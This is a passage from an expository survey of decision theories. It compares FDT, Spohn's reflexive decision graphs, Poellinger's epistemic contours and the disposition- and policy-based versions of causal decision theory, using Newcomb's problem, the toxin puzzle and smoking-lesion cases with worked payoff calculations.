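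Schwarz describes a case in which linking other people's choices to one's own does harm. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. You would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. Suppose, for illustration, that a miserable life is worth 1, a good life 10 and never existing 0, and let r be your credence that your father followed FDT. Suppose also that if he didn't follow FDT, he would have had you anyway. Then having children is worth 1 and not having them is worth 10(1 − r), so FDT recommends having children when r is above 0.9. A CDT agent in the same position has no children, because it knows that it already exists.

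A commenter replied that the case is impossible if every generation is certain to choose alike. The father must have had the same reason to procreate, and so must his father, but the chain has to start with an ancestor who had no such reason. Schwarz answered that he never meant the link to be certain, and that the case is possible if the link is only probable. The commenter also argued that FDT still does better in that version, because following it makes one's own non-existence less likely. But the person deciding already exists, and anyone who gives weight to that fact will find this argument no more persuasive than the original recommendation. Supporters of FDT can reply that a two-boxer likewise gives weight to the box already being full or empty, so neither side is likely to persuade the other with this example.

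MacDermott and colleagues suggest a way to get most of FDT's results without supposing anything impossible. The agent conditions on its decision rule instead of intervening on it, and still ignores its observations. This requires only ordinary correlations between rules and outcomes, which one could in principle collect by watching agents. MacDermott and colleagues think this updateless form of EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to differ only in problems that philosophers already consider doubtful, such as the smoking lesion. However, the agent would give a correlation between its rule and a gene the same weight as one between its rule and a prediction, and the logical node was meant to distinguish them.

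## Adding a node for the agent's decision: Spohn's variant

Spohn also adds a node above the act and the prediction, but his node stands for the agent's decision, an ordinary mental event with causes and effects. So nobody has to suppose that a computation gives a different output from the one it actually gives. If the decision influences the prediction, a causal arrow can represent that influence, and Spohn argues that causal decision theorists should then take one box.

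Spohn had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976. He accepted the usual explanation for why two-boxers end up poorer, which is that rational agents can't help it if someone rewards irrationality. By 2012 this explanation sounded self-pitying to him, and he looked for a way to take one box without giving up what he valued in CDT.

### Two principles about one's own acts

Spohn regards two principles as constitutive of CDT, at least for versions that use only ordinary probabilities. The first, "no probabilities for acts", means that an agent's decision model contains no probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between. The second, "acts are exogenous", means that these acts have no causes in the model, so no arrows lead into them.

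If acts have no probabilities, they must be exogenous, meaning they have no parents in the causal model. Under the Markov condition, a variable with parents needs a probability for each of its values given each combination of its parents' values, and a model without probabilities for acts doesn't include these. An act without parents gives no information about anything it doesn't influence. In Newcomb's problem that includes the prediction, so the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing. Pearl's surgery leads to the same result by deleting the arrows into the act.

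Neither principle implies that acts really are uncaused. In a later talk, *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Spohn explains that the principles describe only the agent's view while it is choosing. An observer may correctly regard the same act as caused, or even determined. Spohn leaves out the probabilities of acts mainly because they don't affect the choice. An agent picks the act whose results it likes best, however likely it was to pick that act. The same is true of EDT, as the earlier calculation for Newcomb's problem showed.

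### Why an agent should model its own deciding

Still, Spohn found the principles hard to square with how people plan and with what they know about themselves.

A plan makes a later act depend on what happens in the meantime, so an agent that adopts a plan accepts probabilities for that act. But many plans are impossible to carry out. If you have lost your glasses, the ideal plan is to look in the office if you left them in the office and in the fridge if you left them in the fridge, but you can't follow it because you don't know where they are. Your act can depend only on what you know when you act, and therefore on your state of mind at that moment. A realistic model of a plan needs a node for that state.

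Self-prediction is another reason to include this node. You know that you will brush your teeth tonight and drive on the correct side of the road tomorrow. If such acts are under your rational control, your prediction of them depends on predicting the situation in which you will decide and what you will then believe and want.

Spohn therefore gives the agent a larger model, a reflexive decision graph, which contains decision nodes as well as acts and other events. Most decision theorists call the act itself the decision node, but Spohn needs to keep the two separate. In the reflexive graph, the agent can have credences about its own acts. To choose, it returns to a smaller graph that omits its present decision node, where both principles hold for the acts it is now deciding on. Spohn thinks this loses nothing useful to the choice, because the agent's forecast of its present act follows from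 its choice and so cannot help to make it.

### The toxin puzzle

The toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983, suits this approach best. A scientist offers you $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight tonight shows that you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. The payment depends only on the scan, not on whether you drink.

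You would gladly put up with a few hours of sickness for $10,000. But by noon the scan is over, and drinking would only make you sick. Since you can foresee this tonight, it seems you can't sincerely intend to drink.

Everything depends on when you decide, so there are two reflexive graphs:

```
    Late decision                    Early decision

  Scan       Decision                   Decision
   |            |                       /      \
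   v            v                      v        v
 Reward        Act                   Scan      Act
                |                     |         |
                v                     v         v
            Sickness                Reward   Sickness
```

You make a late decision at noon, in front of the glass, long after the scan. You make an early decision before midnight, and it causes both the scan result and the act.

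### From the reflexive graph to a choice

Spohn's procedure for getting from such a graph to a choice has five steps:

1. Draw the reflexive graph. Each act has exactly one parent, the decision that brings it about. Add the decision's other effects and its causes.
2. Locate the agent at the first decision node. The agent knows with certainty what state it is in there.
3. Remove that node and add arrows between the remaining variables to replace the connections that ran through it.
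4. Truncate the result by deleting every arrow that leads into an act governed by that decision.
5. Choose the act with the highest conditional expected utility in the graph that remains.

Spohn uses the term "truncated reduction" for removing the node and then truncating. He had already set out the idea in a 2003 paper on game theory.

The rules for drawing the graph are deliberately loose. One decision may govern several acts, and it may come long before them, as when people settle on a holiday months ahead. A decision may also have effects other than the act, and Spohn admits that his whole argument depends on this. The scanner is a fanciful example, but Spohn gives everyday ones in *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*. People reveal what they have in mind through speech, gestures, facial expressions and emotions they can't hide, so others often respond to a decision before anyone has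 acted on it.

The rules for removing a node come from a general account of how omitting a variable changes a causal graph. All arrows between the remaining variables stay. If the omitted variable lay between two others in a causal chain, a new arrow joins those two directly. If it was a common cause of two others, a new arrow runs from the earlier one to the later one. Another rule covers a rarer pattern, which cannot arise when the agent removes its first decision node. Spohn proved that, barring numerical coincidences, the smaller graph fits the probabilities of the remaining variables.

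In a graph that omits some variables, an arrow may stand for a direct influence, a chain through an omitted variable, or an omitted common cause. For example, falling air pressure lowers the reading on a barometer and later brings a storm. If the graph omits air pressure, it has an arrow from the barometer to the storm. The arrow correctly shows that the reading is informative about the storm, but the reading doesn't cause the storm.

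### Why the new arrow starts at the act

In the early version of the toxin puzzle, the decision is a common cause of the scan result and the act. The scan happens at midnight and the act at noon, so the ordinary rule would add an arrow from the scan to the act. But truncation deletes arrows into acts, so the new arrow would disappear. The scan and the act would then be unconnected, and you would do better not to drink.

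Suppose the scientist scans you tomorrow evening instead, and the scanner detects a trace left in your brain by tonight's decision. The act comes before the scan, so the new arrow runs from the act to the scan. Truncation doesn't remove this arrow, and you would do better to drink. Yet the causal structure is the same whether the scan takes place at midnight or the following evening. The decision causes both the act and the scan result, and neither causes the other.

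Spohn concludes that the timing of the scan should make no difference. He therefore changes the common-cause rule for the agent's own decision node, so that every new arrow between an act and another effect of the decision starts at the act, even if the other effect came first. For the early decision, the final graph is:

```
      Scan  <-----  Act
       |             |
       v             v
     Reward      Sickness
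```

One arrow now runs from noon back to midnight. Spohn calls it a "shadow arrow" and denies that it represents backward causation. Like the arrow from the barometer to the storm, it appears because a common cause has been removed from the graph. In the reflexive graph, every arrow is causal and runs forward in time.

Treating early and late effects alike doesn't by itself require arrows that start at the act. We could instead point all the new arrows at the act and let truncation delete them, and the timing of the scan would again be irrelevant. Spohn rules this out because the smaller graph would then lose the information that the decision is a common cause. Two-boxers would reply that the agent should ignore that information when it chooses. The best case for keeping it is that an agent settles on an act by settling its decision, and the decision has both effects. If the agent always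 does what it has decided to do, the truncated reduction gives the same probabilities as an intervention on the decision node in the reflexive graph:

P_a(w) = p(w | do(decision = "do a")).

Plain CDT intervenes on the act, which changes neither the decision nor the scan.

To put numbers on the puzzle, suppose that you would pay $1,000 to avoid the sickness and that the scanner is right 95% of the time. If you decide late, the decision node connects to nothing but the act, so you have a single credence c that the scan found an intention to drink:

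Drinking: c × $10,000 − $1,000

Not drinking: c × $10,000

Not drinking is better by $1,000. If you decide early, the chance of the reward depends on what you decide:

Drinking: 0.95 × $10,000 − $1,000 = $8,500

Not drinking: 0.05 × $10,000 = $500

Drinking is better by $8,000, and it stays better as long as the scanner is right more than 55% of the time. Since you hear of the offer in the evening, you also have some say over which graph applies. The University of Konstanz's *Reflexive Decision & Game Theory*, a summary of Spohn's later research project, treats the choice between committing early and deciding as late as possible as a decision in its own right. If you put off the decision until noon, you can expect not to drink, and the scanner will probably have found no intention at midnight. Deciding early is therefore worth about $8,000 more, if you can do it.

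### Two graphs for Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Ellery Eells, who defended EDT, had put the agent's decision into a graph of Newcomb's problem in 1982. Eells reasoned that if the act and the prediction are correlated and neither causes the other, they must have a common cause, even if nobody knows what it is. The decision is a complete cause of the act, so the unknown cause can affect the act only through the decision. Spohn suggests that we need no unknown cause, because the decision itself can be the common cause:

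```
          Eells                         Spohn

      Unknown cause                   Decision
        /       \                     /      \
       v         v                   v        v
   Decision   Prediction            Act   Prediction
       |          |                   \      /
       v          |                    v    v
      Act         |                    Payoff
        \        /
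         v      v
          Payoff
```

Removing the decision node from Eells's graph adds an arrow from the unknown cause to the act, and truncation then deletes that arrow. The prediction no longer varies with the act, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. Eells reached two-boxing through a different argument, a form of the tickle defence, in which an agent that knows its own decision situation learns nothing more about the unknown cause from its act.

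Removing the decision node from Spohn's graph adds an arrow from the act to the prediction. The result is the graph that gave one-boxing in the earlier table, and Spohn has now explained what the arrow represents.

Eells's argument from self-knowledge is also a problem for this graph. Spohn agrees with Eells that an agent knows its own decision situation with certainty, and in Spohn's graph, too, the decision screens off the act from the prediction. An agent that knows it has decided on one box is therefore equally confident of the million whichever act it now considers, so taking both boxes looks better, by the same reasoning that made one-boxing unratifiable.

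Spohn avoids this by dropping the agent's certainty about its decision, and everything that follows from that certainty, when he derives the smaller graph. This step relies on the principle that acts have no probabilities. He thinks the agent's knowledge of its decision is a by-product of choosing, so the agent shouldn't use it to make the choice. Someone who thinks a decision is rational only if it remains best given that knowledge will still take both boxes.

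In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett defends a similar theory but finds the decision node obscure. The node's values are entire decision situations, each a model with its own beliefs and utilities. The agent gives one value probability 1, and the others are largely undescribed. Barnett also complains that the rule connecting decision situations to acts is only a sketch.

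The unfinished rule matters little in these two puzzles, because maximising expected utility is enough when there is a single decision node. In *Reflective choice* (2025), Spohn has since proposed a rule for agents that foresee changes in their own decision situations. The obscurity of the node is more serious. To compare taking one box with taking both, the agent needs a probability of getting the million for each decision it might have made. But an agent with the same beliefs and desires in both cases would presumably have made the same decision. The calculation works if we let the node take the values "decided on one box" and "decided on both", but then we have to leave open what else would have been different about the agent.

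### Three stories about smoking

The answer can depend on the causal graph even when the statistics stay the same. Spohn shows this with three stories in which smokers get cancer more often than other people. In the first, which is the true one, smoking causes cancer. In the second, familiar from the medical Newcomb case, smoking is harmless and a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. In the third, the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking.

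We can reuse the utilities from the medical Newcomb case, where smoking has a utility 1 higher than abstaining and cancer lowers utility by 10. Let the chance of cancer be 0.8 for smokers and 0.2 for abstainers, and suppose that an agent in the gene story assigns cancer a probability of 0.5.

| Cause of the cancer | Chance of cancer if you smoke | Chance of cancer if you abstain | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
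|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 0.8 | 0.2 | −7 | −2 |
| A gene that also causes the desire | 0.5 | 0.5 | −4 | −5 |
| The desire itself | 0.8 | 0.2 | −7 | −2 |

The gene story has the same structure as Eells's graph, and smoking is the better choice. In the story where the desire is the cause, the desire takes the place of the decision in Spohn's graph for Newcomb's problem, and abstaining is the better choice. Spohn adds that a rational person in this second story would not even want to smoke.

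This is harder to accept than the arithmetic suggests, because wanting to smoke and deciding to smoke are different things. Someone with a strong craving who decides against smoking still has the craving. If the craving causes cancer, abstaining deprives that person of a pleasure without improving their health. Spohn says in his talk on free will that we don't choose our desires as we choose meals from a menu. He thinks people can shape their desires to some extent, so the advice not to want to smoke may make sense over a long enough period. But for an agent that has the desire today and can't get rid of it, the desire works like the gene. Abstaining helps only if the cancer depends on something that would have been different had the agent decided differently.

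### Was the agent committed all along?

In the toxin puzzle, the scientist asks for an early decision, but in Newcomb's problem the agent typically hears about the boxes only when standing in front of them, after the predictor has made its prediction. If the agent also decides only then, its decision cannot influence the prediction, and two-boxing is the better choice.

Spohn replies that an agent can have decided before it starts deliberating. On his account, a rational agent was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this when it deliberates. The predictor could detect the commitment by observing how consistently rational the agent is. He compares the commitment to an unexamined belief. You have probably never asked yourself whether polar bears live in the wild in Africa, but your answer has been fixed for years. He also thinks people who reflect on what to do often find that their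 minds were already made up. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his treatment of Newcomb's problem, but insists it is the only one.

The comparison with beliefs makes it plausible that an agent could be ready to one-box before it has heard of the boxes. But that readiness looks very much like the "disposition" in the standard four-node graph, which has arrows to the act and to the prediction. Plain CDT recommends taking both boxes even with those arrows in the graph. Spohn's graph has the same shape, with his decision node in place of the disposition. It gives a different answer only because he classifies the common cause as the agent's decision, which brings in the rule that new arrows start at the act. So he needs the early commitment to be a decision, not just a trait that makes one-boxing likely.

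It is also unclear how the theory can guide an agent who is standing at the boxes and doesn't know which choice it is already committed to. If deliberating only reveals an earlier commitment, then taking one box is evidence that the opaque box is full but doesn't cause it to be full. If deliberating can still change the agent's mind, the decision comes after the prediction and the late graph applies. Spohn can consistently reply that his theory evaluates the decision at the time the agent made it, but the theory then gives much less guidance to someone who is still undecided in front of the boxes.

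*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn's paper, also concludes that the agent should one-box, but it adds non-causal knowledge to the graph to stay closer to Nozick's original story.

### Can anyone really decide in advance?

Even the toxin puzzle requires the agent to be able to commit itself. Critics object that nobody can do this just by deciding, because whatever you resolve tonight, you can reconsider tomorrow whether to drink. Your earlier resolution is at most advice, which you can ignore. If the real decision always comes at the time of the act, the early graph is never the right one.

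A reflexive graph represents the agent's own view, and in it each act has exactly one decision as its parent. This follows from what Spohn means by being decided. An agent that has decided intends to keep to its decision until the time comes, refuses to reconsider, and doesn't even entertain the thought that it might. Spohn discusses a woman who sincerely promises to marry her fiancé and two weeks later decides, just as firmly, not to. An observer can say that she decided twice about the same wedding. But she could not have foreseen the second decision when she made the first, because if she had expected to decide again, she wouldn't yet have decided.

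This explains why the agent's graph contains a single early decision, but it doesn't show that a clear-headed agent can be in that position. Spohn points out that people often go to bed with a plan and carry it out the next morning, but most such plans still make sense in the morning. In the toxin case, you know tonight that by noon tomorrow your only reason to drink the toxin will be that you decided to. To be in that position, you have to be confident that you won't reconsider, even though you would be better off if you did.

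Some agents could manage it, such as a simple program that stores a decision and carries it out later without recalculating, or a person who keeps to a resolution after the reason for it has gone. The early graph is accurate for these agents, and they can expect to collect the $10,000. The late graph is accurate for an agent that reconsiders every decision when the time comes to act, and a reliable scanner will find no intention to drink. Whether an agent can bind itself in this way is a fact about the agent, and one has to know it before drawing the graph. In *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, Spohn describes precommitment as letting others see that one has decided early, which also assumes that one can decide early.

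### Is this still causal decision theory?

A shadow arrow makes an act count as evidence for something it doesn't cause, which is usually what distinguishes EDT. Spohn expects the objection that his theory is therefore a form of EDT, and he offers several replies. Two-boxing can't define CDT, since Eells also favored two-boxing and philosophers still classified his theory as a form of EDT. All the arrows in the reflexive graphs are ordinary causal ones. Spohn also thinks an evidential connection between an act and something else matters to choice only when the agent's own decision causes both, so he would tell a carrier of the smoking gene to go ahead and smoke.

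Spohn's advice about the gene distinguishes him from a simple follower of EDT. But he called it the hallmark of CDT that whatever doesn't depend causally on the act doesn't depend on it probabilistically either, and the smaller graph satisfies this principle only in a special sense. For Spohn, causal dependence is relative to a set of variables, so once the graph omits the decision, the prediction counts as directly dependent on the act. Most causal decision theorists would refuse to base a choice on such an arrow once they knew that it concealed a common cause, just as they wouldn't move a barometer's needle to prevent a storm.

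Spohn has an answer to the barometer case. Someone who moves the barometer's hand breaks its connection with the air pressure, because that person's decision now causes the reading. An agent that takes one box does not break the connection between its decision and its act, because it brings the act about by deciding. This is a principled reason to treat the decision differently from other common causes, and it shows why intervening on the decision makes sense. But a plain CDT agent can grant this and still ask what it should do given the decision it has already made.

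The label matters less than whether someone could apply the change without knowing in advance which answer they want.

### What does the predictor respond to?

Spohn's two graphs for the toxin puzzle, and the contrast with Eells, suggest a check that meets this requirement fairly well. The check is whether the prediction would be different if the agent decided differently while everything before the decision stayed the same. If so, the graph needs an arrow from the decision to the prediction. If not, the predictor is responding to something earlier, and taking both boxes is the better choice.

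The midnight scanner passes the test if the agent decides before midnight. A predictor fails the test if it relies on a gene, a childhood personality test, or a copy of the agent made before the agent decided. In Yudkowsky's story, the experimenters copy Andy at 7 a.m. and Andy chooses at 8. A different decision at 8 would not change the copy or its choice, so Spohn's variant favours taking both boxes unless Andy had already made up his mind by 7. TDT favours taking one box in either case.

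Many predictors would respond both to the decision and to something earlier. Suppose a psychologist relies mainly on an old personality test but also notices how people look once they have made up their minds. If deciding on one box raises the chance of a one-boxing forecast from 70% to 72%, the decision adds $20,000 to the expected payoff from the opaque box and gives up the $1,000 in the other. Taking both boxes has the higher expected payoff only if the decision has almost no effect on the forecast.

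Newcomb stories often leave this information out. Barnett quotes a version by the philosopher J. H. Sobel in which a psychologist makes the prediction on Friday, offers the agent an extra $1,000 on Monday, and has been right in 199 cases out of 200. The psychologist may have relied on a gene, a detailed study of the agent's childhood, responses to inkblots, "or whatever". The method doesn't matter for Sobel's purposes, because by Monday the agent can no longer influence the prediction. To apply Spohn's variant, we would need to know the method and whether the agent had made up its mind by Friday.

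## Other ways to redraw the graph: non-causal links, dispositions and policies

Poellinger (2012), in *Concrete Causation*, links the prediction directly to the act, so we don't need to know the predictor's method. This link is not a causal arrow, so his graphs need a new rule for interventions. Justin Fisher and Barnett use only causal arrows but intervene on something earlier than the act. Fisher intervenes on the agent's disposition, and Barnett on the agent's policy, a rule that assigns an act to each situation.

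### A link that interventions leave in place

Poellinger calls his graphs causal knowledge patterns. Besides causal arrows, they contain undirected links called "epistemic contours", which represent knowledge that two things go together although neither causes the other. A contour is a one-to-one relation, so the value at either end fixes the value at the other. Contours can connect two descriptions of the same thing, such as a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, where raising one also raises the other.

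In Newcomb's problem, he puts a contour (the broken line) between the act and the prediction:

```
     Decision
        |
        v
       Act  - - - - -  Prediction
        |                   |
        |                   v
        |              Opaque box
         \                 /
          v               v
               Payoff
```

To evaluate an act, the agent does the following:

1. Delete the arrow from the decision to the act and set the act's value, as in plain CDT.
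2. Keep the contour, and use it to read off the prediction.
3. Follow the causal arrows from the prediction to the opaque box, and from there to the payoff.

If the predictor never errs, setting the act to "one box" yields $1,000,000 and setting it to "both" yields $1,000. Contours are exact, so they can't directly represent a predictor who is right 90% of the time. One remedy is to put the errors in the arrow from the prediction to the contents, as though the predictor always foresaw the act but prepared the wrong contents one time in ten. The expected values are then the usual $900,000 and $101,000.

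The two-boxer's argument compares the acts while holding the prediction fixed. Poellinger's rules exclude this comparison because it would give the two ends of the contour in this graph incompatible values. The contour links the prediction to the agent's final act, so it doesn't matter when the agent decides or how often it changes its mind. Poellinger uses the same pattern for two prisoners who know that they think alike. With a contour between their choices, staying silent means one month in prison for each, and confessing means three.

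Poellinger treats the prediction as an image of the act, but it is a separate, earlier event rather than another description of the act. It matches the act only because of how the predictor works, and a two-boxer will say that an intervention should cut any link of that kind. Poellinger's contours survive interventions by definition, so we can't settle this dispute by appealing to the graph.

The graph also oddly implies that taking one box causes the predictor to fill the opaque box but doesn't cause the prediction that led the predictor to fill it. Poellinger accepts this. He concedes that the graph would fail as a description of physical causes, and claims only that it fits how people think about predictions and reactions to them.

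### Poellinger's objections to Spohn

Poellinger developed the proposal further in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*. He objects that Spohn adds a common cause of the act and the prediction, which Nozick's story doesn't mention. Adding one makes the agent predisposed to its choice, so that deliberating means discovering an inclination it already had. This objection concerns the part of the theory that Spohn himself considers weak. Poellinger prefers to picture an agent running small experiments in its head and choosing the act with the best result.

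Poellinger also asks what the arrow from the act to the prediction in Spohn's smaller graph could mean, since Spohn denies that it is backward causation. If it represents a common cause, and that cause is again the agent's decision situation, he thinks the analysis leads to an infinite regress. If it represents some unknown past state, the agent can't experiment on that state and can only observe which values occur together, which is evidential reasoning.

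The regress seems avoidable, because the agent can instead intervene on the decision node in Spohn's larger graph, if the node's values are just the two possible decisions. It is harder for Poellinger to object that the reasoning is evidential, because a contour also carries information from an act to something the act didn't cause.

### Evaluating a disposition instead of an act

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why FDT makes the agent suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", an ordinary claim that might be true. He also points out that FDT closely resembles two older theories, by David Gauthier and by Fisher, that start from the agent's dispositions.

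In the 1980s, Gauthier proposed that a disposition is rational if an agent with it can expect to do at least as well as with any other, and that an act is rational if it expresses a rational disposition. Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* aims to correct faults in Gauthier's formulation. Fisher looks for the "critical point", the latest time before the choice that would have been a natural opportunity for shaping the agent's dispositions. In Newcomb's problem, this point comes before the agent meets the predictor. For each act, the agent supposes that it left the critical point disposed to perform that act, and works out what this would have caused. It then performs the act that goes with the best disposition.

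In the standard four-node graph, this amounts to intervening on the disposition. The arrows from the disposition to the act and to the prediction remain, so the disposition to take one box is worth $900,000 and the disposition to take both is worth $101,000. Including the disposition in the graph changes nothing unless the agent also intervenes on it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) suggests that CDT does badly here because its causal map contains no model of its own decision function, but the four-node graph already contains the agent's disposition.

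Fisher doesn't think intuitions about such cases give a strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT. He argues that his theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality.

### When the disposition and the act come apart

An agent can have the best disposition and still face an act that would pay more. Suppose that 5% of people disposed to take one box lapse at the last moment and take both, and that the predictor reads only the disposition. Having the one-boxing disposition is then worth

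0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.05 × $1,000 = $900,050,

which is $50 more than without the lapses. On Gauthier's account the lapses are still irrational, because they don't express the best disposition. It would be better still to have a disposition that the predictor mistakes for one-boxing but that always leads to taking both boxes, which would be worth $901,000. To rule this out, the theory has to treat a disposition as nothing more than a tendency to act in a certain way, and to assume that the predictor detects that tendency.

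The best disposition can also change with time. A country may be safest if it is disposed to retaliate against any attack, but once an attack has happened, retaliating may do it no good. The philosopher Mark Vorobej argued against Gauthier that after the attack the best disposition is one not to retaliate, so retaliating is irrational by Gauthier's own standard. Fisher's critical point answers this by fixing when the agent compares dispositions, but it doesn't explain why that comparison should still guide the agent after the attack.

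Schwarz's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* discusses this gap between having reason to want a disposition and having reason to act on it. It quotes a defence of one-boxing according to which Rachel, a two-boxer, envies only the choice made by Irene, a one-boxer, whatever reasoning led to it, and nothing prevents Rachel from choosing the same. But Schwarz thinks that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to what one should do in it. If a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer would save you from ruin, he thinks you should obviously pay, even though people who are known to refuse are blackmailed less often. He adds that someone who wanted to build an agent that resists blackmail could give a CDT agent a strong sense of pride without changing its decision rule.

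One can rank decision theories or dispositions by intervening on them and still advise agents to choose by intervening on their acts. Sjölander's model, for example, includes a variable for the decision theory that an agent follows, and he measures how good a theory is by imagining an intervention that makes a whole population follow it. His own theory does best on this measure under certain assumptions, yet it tells agents to maximise their own estimate of the utility that an act would bring about.

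### Choosing a policy

Barnett's policy-based CDT also intervenes above the act, on a node for the agent's policy, with arrows to the act and to anything that predicts or copies the agent. The probabilities in the common formula are

P_a(w) = p(w | do(policy = "do a in this problem")).

Policies that prescribe the same act in the present problem count as the same policy, and the agent is certain to follow its policy. In Newcomb's problem, intervening on the policy changes the prediction, so one-boxing has the higher expected utility, with the same figures as before.

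One of several problems Barnett discusses for this approach is that an agent may have no control over its policy, because the policy is what makes it the agent it is. Barnett answers that a policy is only a collection of pairs, each consisting of a problem and an act, so anyone who can choose the act can choose the policy. This is right by definition, but it doesn't show that the agent controls the physical state on Friday from which the prediction came. A CDT agent could agree that it chooses a pair and still deny that it controls that earlier state.

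Another objection is that the theory addresses a different problem, because what an agent would have done with advance warning seems irrelevant once the agent faces the boxes. Barnett replies that the theory still selects an act for the problem at hand and changes only how the agent evaluates that act.

The remaining problem is that the theory seems to require people to act as if they had made every commitment that it would have been rational to make. Barnett tests this with a gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550 to you. You would get $100 off if you preregistered last year, but you can't remember whether you did. If p is your credence that you preregistered, signing up is worth

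p × $50 − (1 − p) × $50 = $100p − $50,

so you should sign up only if p is at least one half. Yet the best complete plan was to preregister and then sign up, and an agent that simply carried out its part of that plan would sign up however small p was.

Counting policies as the same when they agree about the present act avoids this mistake, because the chance that you preregistered is then p under either policy. If policies also specified whether to preregister, the mistake would return. Barnett says that this way of counting policies is not arbitrary, since someone who is unsure about a past act already treats it as independent of the policy. But uncertainty can't fully explain this, because an agent in Newcomb's problem is also unsure of the prediction, and the theory treats the prediction as dependent on the policy. So the agent needs a view about which past events its policy produced.

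Policy-based CDT also rules out rational irrationality. Barnett considers a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily mad, so threats no longer work on him and the robber has less to fear from him as a witness. Parfit regards taking the drug as rational and the mad behaviour as irrational. Barnett regards the behaviour as rational too, because it is part of the best policy. Even if a policy-based agent had survived without taking the drug, it would let the robber escape without noting his number plate.

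### When did the policy begin?

Barnett believes that the theory is probably equivalent to Spohn's and has clearer notation, since each value of the policy node specifies which act the agent takes. But the two theories' nodes can belong to different times, because Spohn's represents the event of the agent's deciding, while Barnett's represents the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure, which for a computer program is its original source code.

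The two theories can therefore disagree about Yudkowsky's Andy, whom the experimenters copy an hour before he chooses. Andy's code existed before he was copied, so policy-based CDT recommends taking one box whether or not he had already decided by then.

Barnett needs the word "implements" to stop the policy node from moving too far back. In a deterministic world, the initial state of the universe settles what the agent's policy will be, but it doesn't implement the policy, and nobody would say that the agent controls the initial state.

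Physical history therefore matters even when two agents run identical programs. Suppose they play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each $1,000,000, mutual defection pays each $1,000, and a lone defector gets $1,001,000 while the other gets nothing. If two students built the agents by copying an algorithm a professor wrote on a whiteboard, the writing on the whiteboard is the policy of both agents, and each should cooperate. If the professor only asked the students to use their favourite decision theory, and they happened to write the same algorithm, each agent has its own policy, and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other does. FDT recommends cooperating in both cases, because the agents compute the same function.

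An early policy node also raises the question of what to do with later observations. Barnett describes a psychologist who tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he pays the agent $1,000,000, provided he predicts that the agent would have given him $5 on tails. It lands tails, and he asks for the $5. CDT and EDT both refuse. Barnett's agent evaluates its policy as if it didn't know how the coin had landed, so paying is worth

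0.5 × (−$5) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,997.50

and refusing is worth nothing. Barnett admits to having no compelling argument for paying in this case. The best support comes from a different one, in which a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the traveller can sincerely promise a reward. An agent that ignores its later observation that it is safely home can make that promise.

### Do these theories tell the smoker to abstain?

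In the medical Newcomb case, where a gene causes both smoking and cancer, CDT recommends smoking and EDT recommends abstaining. Each of the three theories agrees with CDT here only under a further assumption.

Poellinger treats the gene as an ordinary cause whose influence on the act disappears when the agent intervenes, so the smoker should smoke. This assumes that no contour connects the gene to smoking. If all carriers smoked and nobody else did, the gene would match the act as exactly as an infallible prediction does, and the agent would need some other reason not to connect the two with a contour. With a contour, abstaining would be the better choice, as it is in EDT.

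Intervening on a disposition or a policy gives CDT's answer if the gene comes earlier and is left unchanged. This is Barnett's reason for intervening on the policy instead of conditioning on it, since conditioning would bring back EDT's advice. But Barnett also sees a danger in defining a policy as a physical state, because a brain lesion that causes smoking might count as part of the neural state that constitutes the policy. Changing the policy would then change the lesion, and the theory would recommend abstaining. Barnett finds it intuitive to leave the lesion out but calls where to draw the line in general "worryingly arbitrary".

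Fisher's theory has a similar difficulty with timing. Drescher pointed out that a predictor might work from a snapshot of the universe taken a billion years ago, long before any natural critical point. The theory then recommends taking both boxes. A defender can move the critical point back and evaluate the dispositions of whatever eventually produced the agent. But those earlier conditions may also have produced the gene. If so, supposing that they led to a non-smoker makes it less likely that they led to the gene, and abstaining looks better again.

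| | Copy made an hour before the choice | Snapshot from before the agent existed | Gene behind smoking and cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal knowledge patterns | One box | One box | Smoke, unless a contour joins the gene to smoking |
| Disposition-based theory | One box | Two boxes, unless the critical point moves back | Smoke, if the gene precedes the critical point |
| Policy-based CDT | One box | Two boxes | Smoke, if the gene is not part of the policy |

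Causal knowledge patterns require the least information about the predictor, but Oesterheld notes that they need a new formalism for CDT. They also require the user to judge which correlations survive an intervention. Fisher's and Barnett's theories can use Pearl's rules unchanged, but a user of Fisher's has to say which dispositions the agent could have had at the critical point, and a user of Barnett's has to identify the physical object that is the policy and say when it came into existence.

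## Replacing the conditional credences: Dohrn's variant

The variants so far keep the rule of CDT and change the graph or the point at which the agent intervenes, usually so that taking one box comes out ahead. Daniel Dohrn instead keeps the rule of EDT and changes the credences that go into it, without drawing a new graph. Under his theory, taking both boxes comes out ahead. Adopting CDT would have been a simpler way to get that result, but Dohrn is motivated by a case in which CDT seems to require a man to do something that will almost certainly kill him.

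### Egan's dilemma

*Egan and Agents* (Dohrn 2015) uses a medical Newcomb case from Huw Price to show what is wrong with EDT. Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. Chocolate doesn't cause migraines, but a condition that Price calls PMS, for "pre-migrainous state", makes people eat chocolate and later gives them a migraine. Coco may as well eat the chocolate, as CDT recommends. EDT recommends abstaining, because eating it would be evidence that he has PMS.

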